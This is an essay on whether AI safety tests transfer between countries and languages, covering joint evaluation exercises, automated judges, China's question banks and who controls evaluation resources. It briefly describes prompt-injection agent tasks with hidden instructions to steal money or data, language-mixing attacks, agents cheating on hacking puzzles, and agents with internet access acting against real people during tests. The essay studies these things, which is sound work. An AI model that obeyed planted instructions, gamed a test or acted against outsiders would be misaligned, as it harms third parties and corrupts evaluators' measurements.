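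The same team gives an example of possible bias. A prompt asked for a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The judge accepted an English story whose hero was called Caleb but rejected a Farsi one, whose hero had the Afghan name Perto, for implicitly endorsing illegal weapons. This is weak evidence of bias against the name, because the language changed too. A better test would swap the names and change nothing else.

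The Japanese results show how much a lenient judge can raise a score. Human checkers found 81 unacceptable answers among 400 from one model. The judge caught only 41 of them and raised no false alarms, so its score for the model would have been almost 90%, compared with almost 80% from the human checkers.

Newer research suggests this is a particular danger for pass marks. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), automated judges scored the same content in 23 languages. The judges picked the better of two answers more than 90% of the time in every language, but they gave higher scores in lower-resource languages, those with relatively little text for training models. A country that borrows such a judge could therefore still learn which of two models is safer, but a pass mark set in English might let through answers that would have failed in English.

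Automated judges also disagree when everything is in English. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes one judge that rejected most of the advice it evaluated on regulated subjects, on the grounds that a language model should not give any. So replacing the judge can change the standard even if the prompts and the pass mark stay the same.

People read answers differently too. The joint testers compared similar French and English answers to a question about how an agent might disable copyright protection. The French annotator thought the details were good enough to act on, but the English annotator did not. Legrand's theory predicts this kind of difference. However, Vij and colleagues report that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages arose because the model gave different answers. Differences between annotators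 were a minor cause, at least among specialists who shared a written guide and discussed the hard cases.

### When the law is different

The Canadian team also checked the Cantonese answers, using the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". Eliot died in 1965, and the team notes that the Canadian copyright expired on 1 January 2016. The prompt therefore could not test for copyright infringement in Canada, because a model could reproduce the whole poem without infringing. In a country that protects works for seventy years after the author's death, the same prompt would remain a valid test until the end of 2035.

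Anyone who adapts a test has to choose a jurisdiction as well as a language, because the language of a prompt does not determine which country's law applies. Cantonese speakers live under the laws of Hong Kong, Macau, Malaysia and Canada, among others, and French is an official language in 27 countries. A perfect translation would not have helped in that case, and a more careful judge would have helped only if someone had specified which country's law to apply.

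### What newer models show

The two models in the joint test are now old, so we can infer little about current models from their scores. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of more recent models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as how random its answers are. The researchers collected ten answers to every prompt in ten languages, 1.9 million answers in all.

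They used a method that examiners developed to find unfair questions. If two groups of pupils are equally good at mathematics but one does much worse on a particular question, that question is measuring something besides mathematics. Zhang and colleagues treat each model as a pupil and its safety as the ability:

chance of a safe answer = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The first bracket describes the model, where θ is its general safety and δ adjusts for how it behaves in the language being tested. The second describes the prompt, where β is how hard it is to handle safely in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The multiplier α reflects how sharply the prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones.

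Suppose the model's general safety, θ, is 2, α is 1 and everything else is zero. The chance of a safe answer is then about 88%. If τ is 2 in the Thai version of the prompt, the chance drops to 50%, although θ is the same. Measurement invariance fails for prompts whose τ is far from zero.

After allowing for the general effect of the language, 44% of the prompts compared in Javanese were harder to handle safely than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in each of the other seven languages. These estimates depend on 40 prompts that seemed to work alike in every language, which the researchers had to choose by a rule of thumb.

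The researchers also found that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 from the Grok family. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. They checked whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages, but this explained very little of the difference.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested 18 languages and found the more familiar pattern, with refusals weakening sharply in lower-resource ones. Its attacks included mixing languages and writing one language in another's script, so this result and the previous one may both be right. A regulator cannot assume that English scores are the best case or the worst.

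General skill in a language is also a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks in it. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models on prompts tailored to particular countries. The models averaged 84.7% on a general knowledge test in Arabic and 84.5% in Turkish, yet attacks succeeded 57.0% of the time in Arabic and 39.1% in Turkish. Because the prompts differed by country, the results cannot show whether the language or the country made the difference.

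### Agents that are safe because they are clumsy

The network's next exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks the user openly asked for something criminal. In others the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal money or data. The tools were simulated.

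The two agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. The two automated judges that marked the results disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. These figures look much worse than those from the chatbot exercise, but the models, tasks and languages were different.

The pass rate is also difficult to interpret. An agent could fail an innocent task by using a tool incorrectly, and about 30% of innocent tasks in English failed this way. But if the same kind of error stopped an agent from obeying a hidden instruction, it could count as a pass. The French team concluded that a single pass rate for all the tasks made little sense and that testers should report each type of task separately.

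In Farsi this made one agent look safer than it was. On tests for leaking sensitive information, the weaker agent's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team found many more failed tool calls in Farsi and concluded that the agents were less able to carry out harmful instructions, rather than more careful. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language, like the chatbot in the Swahili example.

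Translating the tools created new problems. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the simulated database, the agent could not find that person. In one Hindi task, an agent translated the names into English and failed, while another left them unchanged and succeeded.

The translators also replaced some local details. Kenya had contributed tasks that mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service, which the translators changed to Airtel Money in the Hindi version. This made the tasks more realistic for Indian users, but the testers acknowledge that such substitutes were not always equivalent. If Airtel Money has different security checks, the Kenyan and Indian scores are no longer based on quite the same fraud.

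*TukaBench* avoids this choice by using two sets of prompts. One set follows an existing English benchmark so researchers can compare results, and the other covers locally relevant harms. A country could publish both scores and use only the first in international comparisons.

### China's question banks

Besides their refusal test, the *Basic Safety Requirements* from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China include a general test of a model's outputs. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of those risks. The bank must cover every language the service supports, which is more than most governments require.

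This looks much like the joint test, which also sent prompts to a model and counted acceptable answers. Some of the harms are also the same. The translators' note on the 2024 version from the Standardization Administration of China says risks such as algorithmic bias, disclosure of personal information and copyright infringement are widely recognised internationally, but describes the guidelines on questions about China's political system and history as specific to the country's censored internet.

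The list of harms draws on Chinese law. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a commentary on an earlier draft, found that the draft's prohibitions generally matched China's existing rules on online content.

The two tests also weight the shared harms very differently. The Chinese bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of eight risks to "socialist core values" and each of nine kinds of discrimination, but only 20 on each of the other 14 risks. Two of those 14 concern privacy and personal information, so 40 questions out of 2,000 would cover both. In the joint test, 148 of the 699 prompts were about privacy.

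A model that gave an unacceptable answer to every privacy question and a perfect answer to everything else would score 79% on the joint test. On a Chinese question bank with the minimum number of privacy questions, it would score 98% and pass easily. Two governments could agree on what counts as a privacy violation and still get very different impressions of the same model from its overall score.

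The scores also have different consequences. A Chinese provider needs its results for registration, whereas the report on the multilingual joint test does not identify which model earned which score.

### Which tests should travel well?

A test of hacking ability seems to avoid most of these problems. In the cybersecurity part of the agent exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office used 119 puzzles in which an agent must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string of text. The agent's answer is either right or wrong, so local law and manners do not affect the score, and nobody has to judge whether a response counts as a refusal.

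Seah and colleagues found that the choice of puzzles mattered most. Both agents solved more than half of the easier set but only about a tenth of the harder one. Most changes to the set-up made little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect in their main analysis, and doubling the amount of text the agents could process produced almost no extra successes.

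Faults in the testing environment were a bigger problem. Both agents failed one puzzle in all ten attempts, and in one transcript an agent could not download a file that an ordinary web browser could reach. The instructions for another puzzle named the wrong file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. A search of the records found signs of such faults in 13% of one agent's failures and 40% of the other's. More capable agents might have worked around them.

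Hacking puzzles therefore seem close to the carburettor end of Kahn-Freund's scale, but a laboratory still has to install them properly. If its network blocks a download that a puzzle needs, it could report that a dangerous model is harmless. It can reduce that risk by first having a person solve every puzzle on its own computers. The institutes mostly divided the variations among themselves, so the exercise is only indirect evidence that different laboratories would get the same score.

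There is even less evidence for biological and chemical weapons, because neither joint exercise measured what a model knows about making them. A written test with an answer key should measure the same thing in another country, since the science is the same everywhere. The results of a trial that measures how much a model helps novices would depend more on the country, because novices in one country may have studied more biology or have access to better equipment.

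Tests of whether a model refuses to help with weapons may transfer less well than tests of what it knows about them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, results for prompts about weapons and theft were among those that shifted most between languages. A test's subject is therefore a poor guide to whether the test will work in another country. A government could use a foreign test of what a model knows about explosives and still need its own test of whether the model will share that knowledge.

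| Test | What stays the same | What depends on the place | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | The task and the correct answer | Network access and working files | Environment faults in 13% to 40% of failures |
| Knowledge of weapons | The science | Little in a written test, more in a trial with novices | Not covered by either joint exercise |
| Refusing to help with violence or fraud | Most of the harm | Wording, the judge, and details such as payment services | Scores varied by language in both joint exercises |
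| Copyright and privacy | The general idea | What the law protects, and for how long | "The Waste Land" in Canada |
| Political speech | The format and pass marks | Almost all of the questions | China's standard |

The two kinds of test also need different languages. Evaluators can test a model's capabilities in the language it handles best, because a criminal can use that language too, with translation software if necessary. They need to test its safeguards in the language in which it refuses least. If a model will explain in Javanese how to make a weapon, someone in London can ask in Javanese and translate the answer, so even a country that speaks only English has a reason to care about the Javanese score.

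## Who has the authority to design, run and interpret the tests?

A government that finds a mistranslated prompt in a borrowed test has to correct the prompt and rerun the test to learn how the mistake affected the results. If another country's institute controls the test, the government can only ask for the change.

Canada's testers were in this position during the multilingual exercise, for which Singapore's institute had written the marking guide. One model explained how to make fake videos of a public figure to spread false news, but its answer was acceptable under the guide because it included a warning. In another case, the models gave no harmful instructions about tracing other people's digital art, but their answers failed because they lacked a warning. Vij and colleagues report that the Cantonese annotator followed the guide in both cases but found the first result "questionable".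 The Canadian team could only record its doubts and advise the network to consider local context next time.

Authority over the tests matters because borrowed laws seem to work better in countries that adapted them or were already familiar with their principles. Japan's lawmakers could adapt an article of French law by rewriting its text. To adapt an AI test, a country also needs computers, access to the model and permission to reuse the questions, because it can't tell whether the revised test works until someone runs it.

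### Twelve African projects

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examine who controls these resources. Their framework has four dimensions:

- Power has two parts. Design authority is control over what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, funding and model access.
- Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use those resources, such as how long they last and whether the evaluator runs the models itself.
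- Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to inform.
- Independence is whether evaluators can choose what to test, run it, publish the results and continue without anyone else's approval.

The researchers searched public documents for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources and selected twelve projects, which fell into three groups.

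| Group | Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the resources | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, sometimes with African contributions | Outsiders | 4 |
| Dependent innovation | An African team | Outsiders, or the team ran no models | 5 |
| Constrained independence | An African team | The African team, at least partly | 3 |

In one extractive collaboration, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans from 120 patients for a study led from Barcelona. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images, but the design and analysis took place in Spain. The researchers trained their model on a single ordinary graphics card, so the cost of hardware did not prevent the African institutions from doing this work.

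The Uhura benchmark is an example of dependent innovation. Masakhane, an African research community, designed it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic in six African languages. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. Masakhane published independently, but OpenAI could have ended its access. Control over the design allowed the team to adapt the tests locally but didn't guarantee that it would, and the team chose to translate English benchmarks.

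Only two projects reached high independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition using about 20 hours of computing time funded by a foundation grant. A group of South African universities measured sentiment in tweets using their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. When African teams designed an evaluation but did not control the resources, they had at most partial independence.

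Some of the classifications are debatable. The South African company Lelapa AI relied on free computing credits from Microsoft and counts as having partial control of its resources, while AfroBench relied on credits from Google and OpenAI and counts as having none. The main pattern doesn't depend on this distinction, because both received the same rating for independence.

### Ten institutes and three exercises

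A shortage of money might explain the African results. To check, Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the network's ten members, most of them rich, did in its three published joint exercises. The report on the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, names only its three leaders, so the evidence about the other members comes from the two later exercises.

| Institute | Exercises it helped lead | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or designed new parts |
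|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the multilingual test, its staff marked Swahili answers and wrote the Swahili analysis. For the agent test, they wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them. France was the only other member outside the leadership to contribute new tasks.

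But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and wrote the instructions for marking them. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. If Kenya's staff suspected that an agent had resisted a mobile-payment fraud only because the simulated payment tool was unrealistic, they could redesign the tool. They would then have to ask Singapore to test whether the agent behaved differently.

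France was able to act on a similar doubt. Seah and colleagues report that its team noticed the automated judge had to work out whether each task was malicious, although the testers already knew. The team wrote simpler instructions for the judge, added a question about failed tool calls, and tried the changes on a model it hosted itself. South Korea also ran its own check, varying how random one agent's answers were, with five runs at each setting. It found no significant effect on the results.

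Canada's role was similar to Kenya's. It translated prompts, marked answers and wrote the Cantonese and Farsi analyses, but there is no record of it running a model or designing a new part of either exercise. Since Canada is a rich country, national income alone can't explain who ran the tests. But Canada may have chosen to specialise in languages, while Kenya may have lacked the equipment to do anything else.

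The EU's AI Office had the opposite role, running hacking tests on agents without designing any new part of the exercise. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) presents this as a technical contribution, and running the tests did give the office practical experience that Kenya and Canada did not get.

### How strong is the evidence?

Adan and colleagues admit that their main finding is partly true by definition, because they treat the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. An evaluator that can't run tests therefore can't be highly independent by their measure. The African cases add evidence that the authority to design tests was never enough on its own. Because there are so few cases, Adan and colleagues call this a documented pattern rather than a statistical result.

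The records also have gaps. Reports may describe the leaders' work in more detail than anyone else's, and may not mention every institute that ran models. Public documents can't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. The twelve projects are not a representative sample. Two of them are Kenya's roles in the joint exercises, so the two parts of the study overlap.

Kenya and Canada also had more freedom after the multilingual exercise than the table suggests. Anyone could download the two models, and Singapore had put the test data and scoring methods into Moonshot, a public toolkit. An institute with suitable computers could therefore have repeated most of the test without Singapore's help. The agent exercise would have been harder to repeat, because one of the two agents was a closed model that its developer controlled.

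The study did not measure whether local control makes a test better. The automated judges in the agent exercise disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Kenya had little control over those judges, and India is not a member of the network. But these are lower-resource languages, so the judges might have done badly whoever controlled them. The network could test this by letting Kenya rewrite the Swahili judge's instructions and checking whether it then agreed with human markers more often.

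### The network's guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its guide to automated tests in July 2026. The guide is mainly for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer.

The guide standardises procedure. Evaluators should first define what they want to measure and choose an existing benchmark that measures it. They should then find the instructions and settings that bring out the abilities they want to test, using questions that don't count towards the final score.

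For example, an evaluator with 200 questions about computer security might use 4 to explore how the model behaves, 150 to improve the instructions and the remaining 46 for the final score. Without this separation, the evaluator might choose instructions that happened to suit the final questions and overestimate the model's ability. Under the guide, evaluators should also keep complete records and compare automated judges with human markers on a sample of answers.

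If the model answers 30 of the 46 questions correctly, it scores 65%. The guide leaves out whether 65% is dangerous, red-teaming (including automated refusal tests), and the design of new evaluations. It therefore doesn't cover most of what the network tested in its own multilingual and agent exercises, or Kenya's work on new fraud tasks.

### Modesty or a missing step?

One explanation for these limits is that members wanted to leave room for local judgement. In a 2024 joint statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had already said that members "retain flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt" risk assessments under international and domestic frameworks. A shared pass mark would have conflicted with that flexibility.

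The Singapore AI Safety Institute defends a similar approach in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a companion article to the guide. It notes that no universal pass/fail standard exists for AI products, because the risks depend on who uses a product and for what. It suggests that evaluators identify failures that nobody should accept, and otherwise compare a product with its earlier versions, similar products or human performance. Evaluators also need to know the local law. Someone testing a hiring tool, for instance, has to know which kinds of discrimination are illegal.

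On the other reading, the guide ends at the point where a score could lose its meaning. Two governments could follow the same procedure, get the same 65% score, and reach opposite conclusions about the model, as Legrand would expect. A government without specialists might also adopt the developer's interpretation because it has no other.

Each reading is right about a different part of the problem. Whether a score of 65% means a model could help someone break into a hospital's network is largely a factual question. The ten institutes could pool their evidence on it, and leaving each to answer alone favours those with the most experts. How much of that risk to accept is a political choice, which the network has good reason to leave to its members. It could still give them more help with the factual question.

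In another companion article, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks evaluators to state a test's purpose, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. In one example, a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, but its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%. Officials who saw that range would know they couldn't conclude that a model with 87 right answers was better, but they would still have to decide whether either model was safe enough.

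The network may not fill the gap soon. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

### Sharing control, and what it costs

Adan and colleagues propose that every participant in a joint exercise have direct access to the models and computing power, and lead at least one part of the exercise, including its scoring. Access should last several years on written terms. Participants should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools they helped build.

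Direct access need not require much computing. Running Kenya's ten tasks once on two agents in nine languages would take 180 of the about 2,800 runs needed for all the fraud and data-leak tasks. Access to closed models is harder to arrange because it depends on their developers. The African projects used company research programmes that all offered temporary support, and researchers had to reapply when it ended.

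Leading part of an exercise takes more staff, because the leader has to write the marking guide, check translations and settle disputes about borderline answers. Adan and colleagues estimate that the report on the agent exercise had four Kenyan authors and twelve from Singapore. A small institute that led part of every exercise might have little time left to test the products people use at home. The members could take turns leading instead, which would spread the work but give each of them control less often.

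Shared leadership can also make results harder to compare. Suppose an agent starts to commit fraud, then stops to ask the user a question. If Kenya counts this as a failure and France counts it as a pass, their scores don't measure the same thing. The members could reduce this problem by reporting each test separately, which, as UK AISI notes, they have already agreed to do. They could also keep one set of tasks with common scoring alongside the tasks each institute controls.

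Wider access to the tests increases the risk of leaks. Leaked questions about biological weapons could help someone make one, and developers could inflate later scores by training models on leaked questions. The Canadian article recommends keeping such material from the public but allows evaluators to share some of it securely with trusted bodies, including members of the network. The risk of leaks is therefore a stronger argument against publishing everything than against giving Kenya the same access as Singapore.

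## Does the comparison with borrowed law hold for AI models sold worldwide?

The history of borrowed law may be a poor guide to AI evaluation, because a copied law does nothing until a country adopts it, whereas an AI model arrives with whatever safeguards its developer has built in. Kenya, for example, would have less need of its own AI tests if the chatbots sold there had already passed strict ones in Europe. The comparison is also doubtful because the tests are unfinished in the countries that write them, different rules can achieve the same result, and foreign influence often comes through business rather than legislation.

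### The Brussels effect

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence on business beyond its borders. A company must follow EU rules to sell in Europe, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two systems. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Bradford has demonstrated the effect in competition policy, environmental standards, health and safety, data protection and online hate speech.

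*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes two forms of the Brussels effect. In the de facto form, companies change the products they sell outside the EU to follow EU rules. In the de jure form, other governments adopt similar rules. Only the de jure form is a legal transplant. If the de facto form is strong enough, people in Nairobi could benefit from European safety rules without any action by Kenya's parliament, and how well Kenya borrowed those rules would matter much less.

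Bradford's theory sets five conditions:

- The market must be too valuable to give up. The EU has about 450 million consumers.
- The regulator must be able to write and enforce its rules.
- The rules must be strict enough that a company that follows them will probably satisfy other countries too.
- The target must be "inelastic", meaning that regulation does not greatly change demand for the product.
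- The product must be "non-divisible". Otherwise, as *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* explains, a company could simply make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

The EU meets the first condition easily and the second at least on paper. Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, describes the AI Office's new powers in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have* (2026). These powers include independent evaluations with access to source code and fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

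The third condition holds only in part. The EU's compute threshold covers more models than California's or South Korea's, but Illinois will require independent audits that the EU does not. The fourth condition is uncertain because a developer could keep a model out of Europe if the rules became too expensive. Most of the debate about AI concerns the fifth condition.

### Can a company split its compliance?

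Christoph argued for divisibility in April 2026. According to Schwab and colleagues, the argument starts from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Companies had to rebuild their systems for collecting data, storing it and obtaining consent, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for other countries.

AI differs from borrowed law because the model can stay the same while the documents that accompany it change. For example, a developer might spend $100 million on training a model and $2 million on the risk assessments that Europe requires. It could then sell the same model in Kenya with a short summary that costs almost nothing to write. Kenyan hospitals would get the model without the risk assessments that explain when it is unsafe to use.

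Iradukunda takes the opposing view that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice act on the model itself. If a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, a second version without that training would cost extra to build, test and maintain.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Christoph makes an exception for the most capable general-purpose models. For these, European rules might eventually require changes to the model if the EU specifies them early enough. The code's safety measures apply to the same models. The positions still differ on whether the code already requires such changes or might do so later. The answer may also depend on whether a company retrains its model or only adds a filter.

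Even if Iradukunda is right, the same model is not equally safe for everyone. Zhang and colleagues found that about a third of the prompts they compared were harder for models to handle safely in Swahili than in English. Officials in Brussels have little reason to test models in Swahili, so a developer could satisfy them and still leave Kenyan users with weaker safeguards.

Someone also has to act when a model causes harm. Schwab and colleagues describe a possible substitute that draws on Iradukunda's work. A country could record serious AI incidents under the same categories as the EU's code and share the records with the AI Office, which has powers over the developer that the country lacks. The country could then rely on Europe's enforcement without copying its law. But the better-resourced partner would tend to set the agenda, and an order to withdraw a model from the European market would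 not remove it from Kenya's market.

So far the evidence for a Brussels effect in AI is weak. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the AI Act to have both a de facto and a de jure Brussels effect. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found the effect less apparent than it had been for e-commerce and social media. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the transatlantic think tank CEPA, reports that most countries have not followed the Act and names Peru as the exception. This fits the adoption data from the twenty jurisdictions. However, a count of copied laws doesn't measure the de facto effect, because developers could change their models worldwide even if no other country copied the Act.

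The comparison with borrowed law is therefore weakest where a safeguard is part of the model and works in every language, because the Brussels effect may then give a country the benefit of a foreign rule without borrowing it. The comparison still applies to duties to report, publish or answer to a regulator, since a company can perform those in one country and ignore them in another.

### Rules that are unfinished at home

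When the Dutch translated Napoleon's civil code, French courts were already using the original. A country that borrows an AI test today cannot count on a similar record of use. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing the most capable systems. Risks now emerge while a company is still developing a model, so a test just before release may come too late. AISI hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and it is not asking for legal requirements.

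Its own test results show how quickly a method can go out of date. Evaluators usually cap the computing power an agent may use on a task. AISI reported in 2026 that raising these caps changes an agent's measured capability and how fast the field seems to be advancing. In the network's earlier exercise, doubling the amount of text that agents could process had made almost no difference. Newer agents may make better use of a higher limit. If so, a country that copied the old cap would underestimate them, even though its test was reasonable when it was written.

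AISI also found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. If an agent finds the answer by a shortcut, its score can overstate its skill at breaking into computers. This problem is unrelated to using the tests in another country, and it affects the puzzles that seemed most likely to work anywhere.

The test environment itself can be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in one hacking test because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people and organisations. A laboratory that had copied this set-up would have had the same weakness. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It was ready to resume most of its work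 around the start of October.

British law is just as incomplete. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists ten gaps. Among them, Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable, and it lacks a legal right to obtain models for testing, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and a power to stop a dangerous system. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have set up institutes like AISI, often with British help. Other governments therefore copied the institution before Britain had given it any legal powers.

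The EU has more law but little experience of using it. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI are four months old, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* says companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. *The EU AI Act*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, says further duties under the Act take effect in stages until 2030. The law firm King & Spalding wrote that the EU proposed to delay the Act's high-risk rules because the arrangements companies needed to comply were not ready.

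In February 2026, Christoph's *The EU's Real AI Leverage* identified three gaps. First, evaluators had no agreed methodology, so a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore could not easily reuse a report written for the AI Office. Second, the official technical standards were late and mainly concerned high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models. Third, the criteria for a serious incident were partly unspecified, and no system existed for using incident reports to correct the tests.

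Time alone may not fix these problems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus and adds that the new safety practices often conflict with established risk management or may even undermine it.

These facts make it much harder to say that a test has lost its meaning abroad. If a laboratory in Nairobi wrongly reports that an agent is harmless, the fault could lie in the laboratory's network or in the cap that British evaluators chose. To find out which, an investigator would first have to run the same test in London.

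Other predictions don't require the original rule to work well. Watson thought that prestige could spread a poor rule as easily as a good one. Walter's theory of mock compliance depends on who bears the burden of obeying a standard, so it applies even if the standard is bad. French law also kept changing after other countries had borrowed it, so AI standards are not unique in being unfinished when borrowed, although AI tests change much faster.

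Other countries also have a chance to help write a standard while it is unfinished. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* argues that the AI Act's international reach fits "experimentalist governance" better than Bradford's theory. In this approach, authorities agree on broad goals, try different methods and revise them based on the results. The words "source" and "recipient" fit poorly if Kenya helps design a test before anyone has adopted it. They still describe much of what happens now, since Kenya wrote fraud tasks for the international network but Singapore ran them.

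Waiting until the standards are finished has a drawback. Christoph also warns, according to Schwab and colleagues, that companies without guidance build compliance systems around their own interpretation of each country's rules. These systems become entrenched and expensive to unify later.

### Different rules for the same job

Legrand would say that two countries that interpret the same test differently have two different tests. A regulator might reply that this doesn't matter if both tests keep dangerous models off the market.

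Comparative lawyers call two rules functionally equivalent if they solve the same problem, however different their wording or legal form. English rules on misrepresentation and duress, for example, deal with some of the unfair conduct that a German court would treat as a breach of good faith. Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz made function the basis of comparison in their standard textbook on comparative law.

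The best earlier evidence for this argument comes from industrial safety. British and Dutch officials attached different legal duties to the same numbers but still ended up with similar land use and levels of risk. AI rules could follow the same pattern. Schwab and colleagues see more than one workable way to arrange testing, and they attribute the differences between countries to the institutions each started with rather than to disagreement about what matters.

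But they studied what official documents say, and left for later research whether anyone receives or acts on the reports those documents call for. Their work shows that several routes exist, but not that all of them lead to safe models. Ale could compare the risk around actual factories in Britain and the Netherlands, but until someone can measure the harm that AI tests prevent, nobody can show that a voluntary test in London works as well as a compulsory one in the EU.

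Functional equivalence also does little to help a government reuse another country's test results. Japan can protect people with rules quite unlike Europe's, but it needs to know what a European test measured before relying on the result.

Christoph's February article proposes a common format for evaluation summaries. Each would give the model's version, the evaluators' access to it, the methods they used to bring out its abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. Red-teaming reports would also state who did the testing, for how long and under what constraints. Each regulator could then judge the results against its own threshold, so countries would not have to agree on how safe is safe enough.

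For example, a developer might report that its model gave harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests. If the developer also states in the summary that two people tested the model in English for three days, a Kenyan official knows that the result is no evidence of how the model behaves in Swahili and little evidence of how it would respond to a determined attacker. The format would show the official what was missing from the test, though it would not make the test suitable for Kenya.

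*Position: AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI "nutrition label", a standard computer-readable file that would accompany a product and report measures of bias, energy use and the origin of its data. Laws would still define what is acceptable, while technical standards would define how a company shows that it complies.

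Wasi and colleagues suggest the label could spread as the software bill of materials did. This is a list of the components in a program, and an American executive order and government purchasing rules made it a practical requirement for many suppliers without any treaty. A description of a model's behaviour is harder to standardise than a list of components, because the model can respond differently to a prompt that nobody tried before certification. Wasi and colleagues recognise this difficulty and propose standards in separate modules with numbered versions, so that the standards can change with the technology.

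Separating what the law requires from how a company proves it is harder than it sounds. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A tool that selects candidates for interviews picks exactly those 100 qualified people.

| Measure of fairness | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Error rates for men and women | No errors in either group, so no bias |
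| Disparate impact | Selection rates for men and women | Women's rate is two-thirds of men's, which suggests bias |

Wasi and colleagues name both measures as acceptable examples and ask companies to explain their choice, because no single definition of fairness is correct. Two labels in the same format could therefore use different definitions of fairness. A government that accepted whichever measure the company preferred would be letting the company make part of a legal decision.

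The proposed label's three main subjects do not include dangerous capabilities such as hacking, which many of the tests discussed earlier are meant to find. Wasi and colleagues also warn that large companies can capture a technical standard and make it too expensive for smaller ones to follow.

Functional equivalence weakens Legrand's argument as a reason not to borrow, because a test can protect a country's people even if it means something different there. But it gives no reason to doubt the prediction that governments will treat scores as comparable when they are not. A common format would reduce that danger if officials read the details as well as the score.

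### Influence without a borrowed law

In 2017 Kenya opened the Madaraka Express, a Chinese-funded railway that cost nearly $3.3 billion. The project put pressure on Kenya's legal system, even though Kenya had not copied a Chinese statute and Chinese leaders insist that they do not want to change their partners' legal systems.

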